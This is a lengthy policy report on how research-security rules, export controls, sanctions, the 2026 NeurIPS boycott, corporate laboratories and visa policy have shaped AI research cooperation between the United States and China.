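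Li, Ma and colleagues ask what American scientists did next. They measure a change of topic by the journals a scientist cites:

pivot size = 1 − cos(journals cited in the new paper, journals cited in earlier papers)

Scores for how far a scientist's topics have shifted run from 0, for citing the same journals in the same proportions as before, to 1, for citing entirely different journals. Someone who used to cite journals A and B equally and now cites B and C equally scores 0.5. After 2018, scientists with Chinese ties moved further from their old topics than the comparison group did. Those who moved lost no significant amount of federal funding compared with similar scientists, while those who kept their old topics lost more.

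Scientists who managed to change topic may simply have had better connections or more spare money, so their results don't necessarily mean that others should switch. Early-career scientists and scientists of Asian descent gained no significant protection by switching, and in the most exposed fields, such as nanotechnology and digital hardware, switching was associated with even larger losses. By the end of 2021, 92% of scientists with Chinese ties were still publishing, compared with 95% of the others.

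None of these studies isolates AI. Jia and colleagues leave it out, and the other two mix it with the rest of computing and many other fields. The survey by Xie and colleagues provides indirect evidence about AI. Engineers and computer scientists were more likely than others to want to avoid federal grants, and their greater fear of doing research explained the difference. The survey has no comparison group, its respondents were volunteers, and it was conducted for an advocacy group founded in response to Chen's arrest. Xie and colleagues warn that the results probably exaggerate the harm.

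The Quincy Institute, a Washington think tank that favours diplomacy, reports in *U.S.–China Scientific Collaboration at a Crossroads* that "advanced neural network applications" declined by 54% as a subject of joint papers over a decade. The institute attributes this to politics. But topic modelling, an older technique for sorting texts, fell by 51%, and a method of water treatment fell by 46%, though neither seems militarily sensitive. Changing research interests must explain part of these declines, and the decade began before the Initiative did.

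The rules probably reduced joint AI research too, but nobody has measured by how much. The effect could be larger than in medicine because AI is more politically sensitive, or smaller because companies fund so much AI research and their researchers have no federal grants to lose.

### Rules in 2025 and 2026

The disclosure system outlasted the China Initiative and expanded. Under the CHIPS and Science Act of 2022, applicants for federal research money must certify that they don't belong to a "malign" foreign talent programme, a category that covers many of the schemes through which China has paid scientists working abroad. Universities must certify that their researchers have had security training. Scientists trying to comply now have clearer instructions than in 2018, but more statements to sign.

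Other rules concern the partner institution. The Pentagon keeps a list of foreign institutions "engaging in problematic activities" and added Shandong University at the end of July 2026, according to Times Higher Education's *Threat to US-China partnerships 'damaging for both'*. An American who works with a listed university can expect closer scrutiny when applying for defence funding. A 2023 Florida law goes further and restricts public universities from employing people from "countries of concern". China Focus' *Fears of a China Initiative Revival Stir Anxiety Among Chinese American Academics* describes a professor who lost his job under it.

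Much of the pressure on universities comes without any new rule. Steptoe's *House Select Committee on China and Federal Prosecutors* reports that in November 2025 John Moolenaar, chairman of the House committee on the Chinese Communist Party, urged Columbia University to end exchange programmes backed by Party-linked groups, citing a student trip as an example. Around the same time, federal prosecutors charged three scholars at the University of Michigan. The law firm Hogan Lovells' *US academic and research institutions face mounting scrutiny over China ties* says even routine business travel to mainland China has become more complicated. A university lawyer reading such news will advise caution even on work the grant rules permit.

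### The Science and Technology Agreement

The two governments also have a US-China Science and Technology Agreement, which is meant to encourage joint science. Deng Xiaoping and Jimmy Carter signed it on 31 January 1979, shortly after the countries established diplomatic relations. Government agencies make their own arrangements under it. The Congressional Research Service estimates that there are about 30 agency protocols and 40 sub-agreements, in areas such as farming, health, energy and earth science.

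The US and China used to renew their Science and Technology Agreement routinely. In 2018, American negotiators secured amendments to address intellectual property theft and forced technology transfer. When that term ended in 2023, the governments needed two temporary extensions and more than a year of talks before they signed a new five-year protocol on 13 December 2024, backdated to 27 August. The House passed a bill, H.R. 5245, that would require the Secretary of State to send Congress the full text and a justification before entering any future agreement. The State Department published the renewed agreement in April 2025.

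The State Department says the agreement now covers only basic research and explicitly excludes work on developing critical and emerging technologies (McKenzie, 2024). That wording might leave room for the most theoretical AI research, since a proof about why neural networks learn isn't the development of a technology. But neither government seems to interpret it that way. An official quoted by The Philadelphia Inquirer (2024) gave earthquake sensor data as an example of what the agreement is for, and *Sino-U.S. Tech Pact Renewed* (Lan, 2024), an article in a Chinese state magazine, lists AI among the excluded technologies.

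The exclusion probably changed little for AI research. The Congressional Research Service doesn't list AI among the main areas of the older sub-agreements, so there was not much official AI work to stop. The agreement covers cooperation between governments, and professors at MIT and Tsinghua don't need it to write a paper together. But narrowing it deprives AI researchers under suspicion of a useful defence, because they can't point out, as a seismologist can, that both governments have endorsed their kind of work.

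### Whether the rules are worth their cost

Officials most often justify these rules by citing theft, which does happen. Olsen cited agents of the Chinese government caught stealing semiconductor technology and even seeds developed over years of research, as well as four recent espionage prosecutions, but he was describing companies and government secrets. Holden Thorp, editor-in-chief of the *Science* journals, wrote in *The China Initiative must end* (Thorp, 2022) that the Initiative had found very little evidence, if any, of trade secrets reaching China prematurely. Basic research is a poor target for theft because researchers intend to publish it, and US export law mostly exempts it for that reason. A spy in a laboratory could still take unpublished data or practical know-how.

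The argument for disclosure is stronger than the argument about theft. An agency can't judge a conflict of interest it doesn't know about, and a professor who hides a paid job in Wuhan has misled the taxpayers who fund her, whether or not she passed on a secret. Critics rarely dispute this, but they object to treating the omission as a crime. Olsen largely accepted that objection when he made administrative penalties an alternative to prosecution.

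Military use is harder to settle, especially in AI, where the same method can sort holiday photographs or find targets. The Quincy Institute accepts that AI raises legitimate security concerns. It wants to build on the 2024 agreement by adding data tracking and a requirement that both sides share, so that joint work can continue under supervision. Chen (2026) reports in *Can science bridge the US-China trust gap* that Zhao Minghao and Chen Yutong of Fudan University in Shanghai also propose narrower cooperation with clearly defined boundaries. It is encouraging that people on both sides suggest something similar, but this helps AI researchers only if someone can say which AI research is harmless. General advances in machine learning are hard to classify this way because their generality also makes them useful to armies.

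Critics also say that the rules punish people for their ancestry. Olsen said that the department's target was the Chinese government, and the rules apply to everyone. Jia and colleagues found that Asian and non-Asian scientists with Chinese ties had similar citation losses overall, which suggests that the ties mattered more than ancestry. But Asian scientists lost more on papers with NIH or Chinese funding, which were the most exposed to investigators. Monica Bertagnolli, then director of the NIH, acknowledged in 2024 that government actions had created "a difficult climate" for Asian colleagues, as quoted in *Pandora's Box*, a commentary on the politics of health research.

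Driving scientists away could also strengthen China, the country the rules are meant to hold back. Departures of China-born scientists rose by 75% after the China Initiative began in 2018, and two-thirds of those who left went to China, according to a brief from Stanford SCCEI, a research centre on China's economy. But the number returning was already growing before 2018, and China's rising salaries and budgets would have attracted some of them anyway.

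Supporters of the rules can answer that China lost more. Aghion and colleagues count 146,000 researchers in China who worked with Americans in 2018, against 99,000 in the United States who worked with Chinese colleagues, and the damage per person was similar. This looks like success if the aim was to slow a competitor, and ASPI concludes that the policies "are having an effect". But the effect on China as a whole was modest, and its upward trend continued. Aghion and colleagues estimate that the decline in papers with Americans reduced China's total output by 4%. They also estimate that China published 60,000 papers in top journals in 2021 instead of 72,000. Both figures assume that policy caused the entire decline.

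The comparison also depends on who has more to learn, and that has been changing. Over the decades the 1979 agreement probably benefited China more, according to China IPR's *The Revised US-China Science and Technology Agreement* (2025), a commentary by a specialist in Chinese intellectual property, but the United States can now gain from contact with a country that leads in several fields. AlShebli and colleagues found that American-led AI papers had already begun to benefit from Chinese co-authors in the years before 2021. A rule that made sense when knowledge flowed mostly towards China harms the United States more as the flow evens out. The rules have also often discouraged contact by the Americans who could judge what China knows.

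## Export controls, sanctions and the 2026 NeurIPS dispute

Research-security rules mostly affect scientists who take federal money, but export controls apply to everyone in the United States, including the companies that fund much AI research. An export control is a law that requires a licence to send listed goods, software or know-how to foreign countries or persons. It can still apply to American technology after it has left the country. Joint AI research with Chinese scientists has been able to continue because the US government excludes openly publishable research from these laws, so Americans don't need a licence for every conversation. The controls still affect basic research indirectly, by limiting the computing power of Chinese laboratories and by making people unsure what they may do.

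### What the United States controls

The main body of law is the Export Administration Regulations, which the Commerce Department's Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS) writes and enforces. They cover goods with both civilian and military uses, related software, and technology, which here means roughly the know-how for making or using such goods. Sharing know-how with a foreign person inside the United States can also count as an export, which lawyers call a deemed export. Stony Brook University's *Export Administration Regulations (EAR)* explains that a foreign person can receive controlled technology by inspecting an item that reveals it, or through a conversation or a letter, in the United States as well as abroad.

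In AI, the most important export controls are those on chips. BIS has restricted sales of the most advanced chips to China since October 2022 and has widened the restrictions unevenly since then, according to the law firm Morrison Foerster's *BIS Issues Interim Final Rule Targeting GPU Remote Access* (2026). In January 2026 BIS loosened its policy on chips as powerful as Nvidia's H200, judging each application to sell them to China separately instead of normally refusing it, according to Mondaq's *Administration Policies On Advanced AI Chips Codified, With Reverberations Across AI Ecosystem* (2026). Exporters had to show, among other things, that American buyers would still have enough chips. A day later President Trump put a 25% tariff on advanced chips that enter the United States on their way to foreign customers.

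US officials also restrict dealings with particular organisations, which they name on public lists. These lists have very different consequences.

| List | Agency | What it restricts | Effect on a joint paper |
|---|---|---|---|
| Entity List | Commerce | Sending American goods, software and know-how to the organisation | None in export law, if the research is open |
| Specially Designated Nationals (SDN) list | Treasury | Almost all business and services | Writing together could break the law |
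| Chinese military-industrial companies list | Treasury | Buying and selling the company's shares | None |
| Section 1286 list | Pentagon | Nothing directly, but it influences defence grants | Closer scrutiny of the American partner |

Even SDN sanctions allow some scientific publishing work. In 2004 the Treasury's sanctions office said that publishers could carry out ordinary peer review and copy-editing for sanctioned authors, according to Caixin Global's *Top AI Conference Tightens Sanctions Compliance, Snaring Chinese Tech Giants* (2026). Substantially rewriting a sanctioned author's work, or co-writing it, could count as a prohibited service.

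### The exemption for open research

The exemption for open research dates from the Cold War, when scientists feared that efforts to keep technology from America's adversaries would also hold back ordinary science. Ronald Reagan responded in September 1985 by issuing *National Security Decision Directive 189* (White House, 1985). It defined fundamental research as basic and applied research in science and engineering whose results scientists ordinarily publish and share widely, as opposed to proprietary research and industrial development. The products of fundamental research were to stay unrestricted "to the maximum extent possible", according to a White House statement (Reagan Library, 1985).

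The government would mainly rely on classification to control dangerous results. This is a demanding standard because officials have to decide in advance that a project is secret, rather than object later to who read the paper. *Continuing debate over science and secrecy*, an article in the Bulletin of the Atomic Scientists, welcomed the policy but warned that the directive and the memorandum circulated with it left the administration a loophole.

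The directive is still in force, and export law has its own version of it, the fundamental research exclusion. Section 734.8 of the Bureau of Industry and Security's regulations, *"Technology" or "software" that arises during, or results from, fundamental research*, excludes know-how and software produced by fundamental research from export law if the researchers intend to publish them and have not accepted restrictions for proprietary or national security reasons. Reagan's directive covers federally funded work at colleges, universities and laboratories, but the regulation isn't limited to federal money or universities. A scientist at a technology company can also use the exclusion if her employer lets her publish freely.

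The exclusion covers only the results of research. It doesn't cover equipment, so a professor can't send controlled chips to a Chinese colleague just because their experiment will be published. It also doesn't cover controlled know-how that someone brings into a project to do the research. Once a university or company decides to keep a result private, that result can fall under export law like any other technology.

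### An algorithm, a chip design and rented computing time

If a computer scientist in Seattle finds a faster way to train neural networks and posts the paper and code online, export law doesn't restrict who may read or use them. Even engineers at Huawei, a Chinese telecoms and chip company on the Entity List, may do so. She may also discuss the method with a co-author in Nanjing before posting it, because the Code of Federal Regulations (2018) treats work as published if its authors have submitted it for publication to co-authors, editors or reviewers, including foreign ones, or to the organisers of an open conference. Without this provision, a joint paper could need a licence until it was published.

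The same scientist also has an unpublished design for an AI chip, and a doctoral student from China wants to work on it. If she is free to publish the design and plans to, she can show it to him. She can still do so if a company sponsoring the work checks the draft for its own secrets or asks for a short delay to protect a patent. But if she has agreed that the sponsor can veto publication, explaining the design to the student may count as an export to China, even if they are both in Seattle. Whether she needs a licence depends on the design, the student's nationality and affiliation, and what he will do with it.

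Sharing an unpublished AI model would probably cause a researcher less trouble than sharing a chip design. In January 2025 the Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS) added the trained parameters of some advanced models to its control list as part of the AI Diffusion Rule, a worldwide licensing system that the Biden administration introduced in its last days. BIS never enforced the rule and formally removed it, including the control on parameters, in November 2026, according to the law firm Holland & Knight's *Controls In The Cloud* (2026).

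Rented computing time is harder to control. If a university laboratory in Beijing rents Nvidia chips in a Malaysian data centre and runs its experiments over the internet, the chips never enter China. WilmerHale's *US Government Restricts Remote Access To Advanced AI Chips* (2026) recounts that BIS had advised that providing computing capacity was outside export law because the provider didn't ship anything to the user. In October 2023 BIS barred the export of advanced chips to third countries "for an entity" based in China, but it didn't say whether renting out the chips counted.

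*Addressing Remote Access to Advanced Semiconductors* (2026), a rule from the Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS), took effect on 19 November 2026. Companies now need a licence to supply advanced chips to a data centre anywhere in the world if they know it will provide a large amount of computing power to customers based in China, Macau or another country under an American arms embargo. A data centre that starts serving such customers later needs a licence too. BIS says it will judge applications case by case.

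BIS defined a large amount as more than 12 million units of total processing performance, which combines a chip's speed with the length of the numbers it handles. That is about 750 of Nvidia's H100 or H200 chips, according to a TechCrunch estimate reported in The Vanguard USA's *BIS Rule Targets Remote Access to US AI Chips Abroad* (2026), or about 16,000 units per chip. If the Beijing laboratory rents 64 chips, it uses about 9% of the limit. But the limit appears to apply to the total that one data centre, or a group of linked ones, supplies to such customers. If a Chinese company already rents 700 chips in the same building, the laboratory's 64 bring the total to 764. The operator must get a licence or refuse a customer, and a university is likely to be the less profitable one.

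BIS calls the customers both "companies" and "entity", so they probably include university laboratories, though the wording is open to dispute. It exempted the recommendation systems of online shops and social networks because they are less of a threat to national security. BIS mentions no such exemption for university research in its summary of the rule.

### Less computing power and more doubt

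The chip controls aren't aimed at basic research. BIS cites weapons, cyber-espionage and disinformation to justify the November rule. The Associated Press article *Trump Administration Moves to Block China from Indirect Access* (2026) describes the rule's purpose as limiting China's ability to train its best models on American chips. The rule came soon after Jensen Huang resigned as chief executive of Nvidia following scrutiny of his ties to a Chinese executive who had led a Singapore company suspected of diverting chips to China.

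Laboratories need the same chips to study large models as to build them. Research on the mathematics of learning may need only a desktop computer, but studying how a model's abilities change as it grows requires training many models, some of them large. The controls therefore probably do the most damage to large experiments, which are expensive and often take place in companies. They could either encourage or discourage joint work. A Chinese group that is short of chips has a good reason to find an American partner who has them, but it has less to offer that partner, and the two may be unable to repeat each other's experiments.

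Until recently, Chinese laboratories could often get around the shortage of advanced AI chips by renting computing power abroad. In the early 2020s Malaysia, Singapore, Indonesia and Thailand became some of the largest importers of these chips, and data centres there rented much of that capacity to Chinese customers, according to the National Law Review's *BIS Buys a New Toaster* (2026). Any harm to basic research from the chip controls was therefore probably smaller than the sales bans would suggest. That could change in 2027, because data centres that already provide large amounts of computing power to Chinese customers have until mid-February to get a licence. BIS now also requires licences for most advanced chips going to those four countries and Brazil.

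BIS also asserts that renting these chips to Chinese companies has been illegal since 2023. The National Law Review describes this as a surprise to much of the industry, and Morrison Foerster calls the agency's claims about past deals contestable. WilmerHale notes that BIS had lobbied for a bill to give it power over remote access, which suggests it once thought it lacked that power. A university lawyer following official advice in 2024 would have told a professor that a Chinese co-author's rented chips weren't a problem. That lawyer now has reason to be more cautious about any question BIS hasn't clearly settled.

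In May 2025 BIS warned that using Huawei's Ascend chips "risks violating" American export law and advised users to check first that the supplier had the necessary permissions, according to Mondaq's *BIS Rescinds Its AI Diffusion Rule And Issues Compliance Guidance*. An American scientist may therefore need legal advice before running an experiment on a Chinese partner's computers if they use Ascend chips.

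Universities are sometimes stricter than the law requires. The University of South Florida's *Resources for SRAs*, written for its research administrators, says that the exclusion doesn't cover collaborations with "listed prohibited or debarred parties". That is sound advice about people on the SDN list, since Treasury sanctions are a separate body of law. For a Chinese university on Commerce's Entity List, it goes beyond the text of section 734.8, which has no exception for listed organisations. The advice still makes sense for the university, which could face penalties for an unlawful project and loses little if a lawful one never starts.

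Political pressure adds to this caution. In February 2026 two congressional committee chairmen, John Moolenaar and Charles Grassley, wrote to NASA and the FBI about a Stanford professor who held a post at a Chinese research centre on the Entity List. According to Mondaq's *Fundamental Research, National Security, And The Quiet Shift Facing Universities*, they counted about 58 of the professor's papers that acknowledged Department of Energy support, 31 of them written with that centre. Their legal complaint was about a separate law that restricts NASA's cooperation with China, but scientists who learn of the letters will probably conclude that a listed partner is dangerous even for published work.

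A bill before Congress since September 2025 would bar federal money for fundamental research with a broad range of Chinese universities, and in July 2026 the National Science Foundation announced plans to bar the use of its grants for work with organisations on several government lists (Mondaq, *New NSF Policy On Collaborations With Restricted Entities Raises Significant Compliance Risks*, 2026). The fundamental research exclusion would remain in force, but it would protect federally funded scientists much less, because they could lose their grants over work that needs no export licence.

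### The order to cut off foreign users of two AI models

In June 2026 the US government used export law for the first time against particular AI models. Anthropic, an American AI company, had just released Fable 5 to the public and Mythos 5, a version with fewer safeguards, to trusted partners. Late on 12 June it received an order to suspend access for all foreign nationals, including its own foreign employees, wherever they were. Anthropic switched off both models for everyone, as it explained the same day in its *Statement on the US government directive to suspend access to Fable 5* (2026).

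Anthropic said that the government's letter gave no details of the security concern. The company understood that officials had learned of a way to get round Fable 5's safeguards, but argued that the method had revealed only a few minor software flaws that other public models could also find. Engadget's *US government allows Anthropic to redeploy its Mythos and Fable AI models* (2026) reports that Amazon and other companies had warned the government about such methods. The Commerce Department first let around 100 American organisations use Mythos 5 again, then lifted the controls on both models on 30 June, after Anthropic agreed to look for and address security risks.

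The order treated a Chinese user the same as a Canadian one. Chow (2026), in *US blocks foreign access to Anthropic's newest AI models over security risks*, called it unprecedented and a sign of Washington's increasingly hands-on approach. The order lasted 18 days, so it can't have prevented many research papers.

The June order matters for cooperation because American laboratories employ many foreigners. Anthropic didn't try to separate its users by nationality, and a university would have the same difficulty with a model that a whole department uses. If a research group relies on a commercial model to write code or analyse results, a similar order could leave its Chinese doctoral students and other foreign members without a tool their American colleagues still have. The fundamental research exclusion wouldn't help, since a company that sells access to a private model isn't publishing it.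 BIS removed its general control on model parameters in November, but the June order shows that the government can restrict a single model within hours without a general rule.

### China's draft controls on AI technology

On 16 October 2026 China's commerce ministry proposed its own limits on exports of 23 AI technologies, including some involving models, AI agents and computing clusters. According to AsiaOne's *Beijing seeks tighter grip on AI exports amid US rivalry* (2026), the draft covers deploying restricted models overseas but not access through websites, apps and programming interfaces. A foreign scientist could therefore keep using a Chinese chatbot even if the company that built it needed a licence to install the model on a foreign server.

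The ministry would exempt technology already public through papers or open-source releases, and it plans a simpler licence for open-source exports. It said that most AI technology would stay freely exportable and that one aim was to prevent misuse. These exemptions would protect most of what foreign researchers now get from China, which is mainly papers and downloadable models.

The Chinese draft's exemption for papers seems narrower than the American one. US law excludes research that scientists intend to publish, while the draft exempts only what is already public. Co-authors often exchange unpublished notes, code and results for months before a joint paper appears. If the final rules keep this limit, a scientist in Hefei working on a listed technology might need a licence to email an early result to a co-author in Chicago.

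ChinaTalk, a newsletter on Chinese technology and policy, reports in *MOFCOM's New Rules and the Future of Chinese AI* (2026) that exporters of the listed technologies must already register in advance, and that this requirement lasts until a final list takes effect. The commerce ministry doesn't appear to have issued that list as of early December 2026. Much will depend on how officials treat academic exchanges, which they could easily leave alone. American experience with grant forms suggests that even light paperwork discourages scientists if mistakes could lead to an investigation.

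### The NeurIPS dispute

In March 2026 the organisers of NeurIPS, the machine learning conference, misjudged what American sanctions law required of them. On 23 March the California-based NeurIPS Foundation published a handbook for people submitting papers that year. According to Global Times' *Top AI conference NeurIPS issues apology for following US sanctions policy*, the foundation said it couldn't accept or publish work from anyone on the SDN list, or from anyone it reasonably believed to be affiliated with a listed party. It linked to a government search tool for details.

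That tool covered far more than the SDN list. The Wire China found dozens of Chinese organisations in it, including large telecoms firms and the AI companies Megvii and CloudWalk. Authors who followed the link would have concluded that scientists at Huawei, a former sponsor of the conference, could no longer submit papers. Reuters reported the policy that way in *China boycotts top AI conference after ban on papers from US-sanctioned entities* (2026). The foundation may also have been too strict towards people on the SDN list, because the Treasury had allowed ordinary peer review of their work since 2004.

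Chinese professional bodies reacted within two days. On 25 March the China Computer Federation urged Chinese researchers not to submit papers to NeurIPS or do any work for it, and threatened to remove the conference from its list of recommended venues. The threat was serious because many Chinese universities use that list to judge researchers' work. The Chinese Association of Automation joined the boycott on 26 March, and the China Society of Image and Graphics also protested.

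On 27 March the China Association for Science and Technology, the country's largest federation of scientists and engineers, stopped accepting applications for funding to attend NeurIPS. It said it would spend the money on Chinese conferences and on foreign ones that respected Chinese scholars. It also stopped counting papers at NeurIPS 2026 as representative work in its own evaluations, though specialist societies could still judge their academic value.

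The foundation reversed its policy the same day, four days after it published the handbook. In its apology, NeurIPS said that the tool included a "significantly broader set of restrictions" than the foundation had to follow, and blamed a miscommunication with its lawyers. It replaced the link and said its policy was now the same as in earlier years and in line with those of ACM and IEEE, the two big professional bodies in computing. It explained that the restriction was meant to apply only to those on a list aimed at drug traffickers and terrorist groups.

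The reversal didn't end the boycott. The Wire China reported in mid-April that the funding was still unavailable and that some Chinese scientists had refused invitations to help oversee the review of papers. Jiang Nan, an associate professor at the University of Illinois Urbana-Champaign, also declined to review for NeurIPS for the first time since 2020, according to Caixin Global.

Other researchers were angry for reasons that had little to do with China. Some thought the foundation should leave American jurisdiction, according to The Transmitter's *Neuroscience conference policy draws confusion, apology*. Anthony Zador, a neuroscientist at Cold Spring Harbor Laboratory in New York, said the original policy would have been "pointless and self-destructive". The corrected handbook still includes a warning that the foundation must obey US sanctions and trade law, as must any organisation based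 in California.

US law didn't require the foundation to exclude Huawei's scientists, and the foundation says it never meant to. But the mistake was easy to make, because conference organisers could face penalties for breaking sanctions law and usually only complaints for turning away lawful papers. NeurIPS received enough complaints to change course within a week, probably because Chinese researchers write more of its papers than anyone else. A small workshop or journal might make the same mistake, turn away a few authors and never hear about it, so such cases are likely to be more common than the news suggests.

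The Chinese response was also broader than the problem. The policy threatened people at companies on American lists, but the federation withdrew travel money from all potential applicants, including scholars at universities on no American list. It didn't have to do this, especially after an apology. The boycott also suited China's policy since 2020 of encouraging researchers to publish at home, which may help explain why a public correction didn't end it.

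Attendance figures for this year's NeurIPS don't exist yet, because the conference will run from 6 to 12 December in Sydney, with smaller gatherings in Atlanta and Paris (NeurIPS, 2026). NeurIPS announced in August that it had received 477 workshop proposals, significantly more than the year before. This suggests that interest in the conference as a whole held up, but workshop organisers come from all over the world, so even a successful Chinese boycott might not show in the total.

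The number of accepted papers with Chinese authors would be a better test of the boycott's effect, but no such count is known so far. The boycott may have had less effect on papers than on travel. A doctoral student in Beijing who wants a job abroad still has good reasons to submit to NeurIPS, regardless of which papers one federation counts. Skipping the conference is a smaller loss, especially when nobody will pay for the flight. If fewer Chinese researchers went to Sydney, they would have fewer chances to meet potential American co-authors.

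## American company laboratories in China and the movement of researchers

Many American and Chinese AI researchers could meet without conferences because they worked for the same company. American technology firms began opening research laboratories in China in the late 1990s, and Chinese firms later opened some in the United States. These laboratories didn't depend on federal money, so they avoided most of the trouble that professors had with grant forms. But they needed both governments to tolerate them, and scientists to be free to travel and change jobs.

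### How a laboratory abroad shares research

An American company that opens a laboratory in Beijing hires mostly local scientists, pays them well, and gives them computers and colleagues in other countries. If it lets them publish, anyone can use the results. Some of the staff move to headquarters. Others leave to start companies or join local ones, and student interns go back to their universities knowing how a strong research group works.

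An American company's laboratory in China gives the country trained people, who know things that published papers leave out, such as which experiments failed and why. The papers themselves are equally available to readers in other countries. The company gets an early chance to hire talented students and hears what its Chinese competitors are working on.

Counts of joint papers are a poor measure of research at American company laboratories in China. If Microsoft employees in Beijing and Redmond write a paper together, it counts as US-China work even though they share an employer, but a paper by the Beijing staff alone counts as purely Chinese although an American company paid for it.

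### Microsoft Research Asia

Microsoft opened its Beijing laboratory in 1998. Its most famous result came in December 2015, when He Kaiming, Zhang Xiangyu, Ren Shaoqing and Sun Jian published a way of training much deeper neural networks. A neural network passes data through a series of layers, and more layers ought to help. Beyond a certain depth, though, networks did worse even on the data they had trained on. This was strange, since the extra layers could simply have passed their input along unchanged. Training just didn't find that solution. The four researchers made it easy to find by adding a shortcut around each block of layers:

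y = F(x) + x

Here x is the block's input, y is its output, and F(x) is whatever the layers learn to add. A block with nothing useful to add only has to push F(x) towards zero. The team trained a residual network with 152 layers and won that year's main image-recognition contest. Today's large language models use the same shortcut.

"Deep Residual Learning for Image Recognition" (2015) was basic research from Microsoft's laboratory in Beijing, and anyone in the world could read it for free. Three of the four researchers later went to Chinese companies. Sun Jian and Zhang Xiangyu joined Megvii, a facial-recognition firm that the US government put on the Entity List in 2019. Ren Shaoqing co-founded Momenta, which makes self-driving technology. The fourth, He Kaiming, moved to Facebook's research laboratory in California and is now a professor at MIT.

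Other former staff became senior leaders at SenseTime and the AI company DeepSeek, according to *Microsoft retreats in China but AI boom helps it keep a window open*, a Reuters report in The Standard based largely on company insiders. Zhang Lei worked at the laboratory in 2002, when two of its teams were competing to build the better face-detection algorithm, according to an October 2026 profile by Leiphone, a Chinese technology news site. Colin Huang, who later founded the online retailer Pinduoduo, is among those who call Zhang their mentor.

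Microsoft began moving some of this work out of China in 2023. That June, the Financial Times reported that the laboratory was seeking visas to send leading AI researchers to a new site in Vancouver (summarised in TechNode, 2023). Techcouver (2023) put the number at 20 to 40 people and attributed the move mainly to poaching by Chinese technology companies and political tension between the two countries. Some researchers also feared harassment by the authorities. Microsoft disputed the number, and the laboratory denied that it was leaving China (Pandaily, *Microsoft Research Asia Refutes Rumors of Relocating from China to Canada*, 2023).

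The denial was accurate, but insiders told Reuters that Microsoft had considered closing the laboratory before deciding to relocate some of its best people instead. In 2024 it offered 1,000 top engineers in China a move to the United States or one of three other Western countries, and only about a third accepted. Many senior engineers left for Chinese universities and companies, where they could do research of the same quality and stay near their families.

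Microsoft Research Asia now has staff in Beijing, Shanghai, Hong Kong, Vancouver, Tokyo and Singapore, according to its *About us* page, and still does both basic and applied research. The Singapore laboratory opened in July 2025 to pursue what Microsoft Research calls "fundamental and applied AI research". In September 2026 Microsoft announced a new chairman for its wider Asia-Pacific research and development group after the previous one retired, which suggests that the company is not about to leave China.

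The people who remain in Beijing work under tighter limits. Microsoft's president, Brad Smith, told American lawmakers in 2023 that the company did no research on quantum computing or other sensitive technologies in China. Export controls also keep its engineers there from using the most advanced chips and models. A laboratory can publish good theory under these rules, but it will struggle to attract people who want to study the largest models.

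### Laboratories that closed

Google announced an AI research centre in Beijing in December 2017, led by Fei-Fei Li, a Stanford professor then working for the company. Amazon and Microsoft announced their Shanghai laboratories nine months later. The Reuters story in Lincoln Daily News describes commercial motives, with AI looking like an easier way into the Chinese market as content rules tightened and a trade war threatened. It also reports little sign that AI laboratories would help the companies gain access for their other businesses. China was still blocking Google's search engine, and Amazon had already had to scale back its cloud business there.

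Microsoft's Shanghai site survives. It is less clear what became of the Google centre after Li returned to Stanford in 2018. IBM closed its Chinese research and development operation in August 2024, affecting more than 1,000 people, and cited falling sales in China. Amazon closed its laboratory in July 2025. Wang Minjie, a scientist there, attributed the closure to strategic adjustments amid US-China tensions, while Amazon described job cuts across its cloud division. The stated reasons for the closures are partly commercial in each case, so it would be wrong to attribute all the closures to Washington. But the commercial case for a laboratory in China had weakened partly because of politics. China has pushed its own institutions towards domestic software since 2017, and the country provided 1.5% of Microsoft's revenue in 2024.

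Chinese companies also opened AI laboratories in the United States. Baidu, which runs China's main search engine, opened one in Silicon Valley in 2014 under Andrew Ng, who had helped start Google's deep-learning team. Tencent opened one near Seattle in 2017 under Yu Dong, formerly of Microsoft, and Alibaba included two American sites in the research academy it announced that year. Baidu's Silicon Valley researchers worked on speech recognition in English and Mandarin, and in 2017 they published measurements showing that a network's error falls predictably as its training data grow. This was an early version of the scaling laws that companies now use to plan large models. Dario Amodei, who runs Anthropic, worked at the Baidu laboratory from 2014 to 2015. Knowledge thus moved from a Chinese company to American ones, much as it had moved out of Microsoft's Beijing laboratory.

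### Limits on investment

Investors can also carry know-how across borders, and both governments have restricted them. In August 2023 President Biden ordered limits on American investment in Chinese AI, chips and quantum computing, arguing that American investors bring managerial help, contacts and access to talent as well as money. The Treasury's rule took effect on 2 January 2025. Among other things, it bans investment in Chinese companies that develop AI for military use or mass surveillance, or that train models using more than 10²⁵ computing operations, somewhat less than GPT-4's training is thought to have taken. Investors must report deals involving models trained with more than 10²³ operations.

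The rule also covers new subsidiaries and joint ventures, so an American company couldn't open a laboratory in China to train a very large model. An exception lets companies keep funding work that their Chinese subsidiaries were already doing. Congress passed a broader version of these limits in December 2025. The limits don't prevent researchers from writing papers, and most basic research needs far less computing power than the thresholds. They are more likely to keep new laboratories from opening, because few companies want to build a research group whose growth the Treasury caps.

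China added its own limits in 2026. Meta had bought Manus, an AI company that started in China and moved to Singapore, for $2 billion. Beijing ordered Meta to unwind the deal and then moved to limit American investment in sensitive technology firms, according to Bloomberg's *China broadens travel curbs to encompass family of top AI talent*. Chinese founders can no longer count on escaping either government's rules by moving abroad.

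### Students and visas

Far more people move between the two countries through universities than through company laboratories. American universities hosted 254,458 Chinese students in the 2025–26 academic year, 4% fewer than the year before, according to the Institute of International Education's *U.S. Colleges and Universities Host 1.1M International Students in 2025-2026 School Year* (2026). The number of Chinese graduate students fell by 5%, to 114,043. The overall number of Chinese students was almost a third lower than in 2019–20, when it was 372,532. These totals include graduates on a scheme that lets them work in the United States for up to three years after their degree.

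Since 2020 the US government has refused visas to graduate students and researchers with ties to Chinese institutions that it links to the military. In May 2025 Secretary of State Marco Rubio said the government would "aggressively revoke" the visas of Chinese students with Communist Party connections or in critical fields. The State Department also paused student visa interviews worldwide, then resumed them with more screening of applicants' social media, according to UA.News' *New international student enrollment in the US falls 18%*. But by August President Trump was saying that 600,000 Chinese students would be welcome. In September he imposed a $100,000 fee on new H-1B visas, which many foreign researchers use to work in the United States.

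The government has since proposed a fee of up to $100,000 for each student a college recommends for work after graduation, according to Higher Ed Dive's *International student enrollment fell 2.7% in 2025-26*. A judge has blocked a separate plan to limit student status to four years, less time than many doctorates take.

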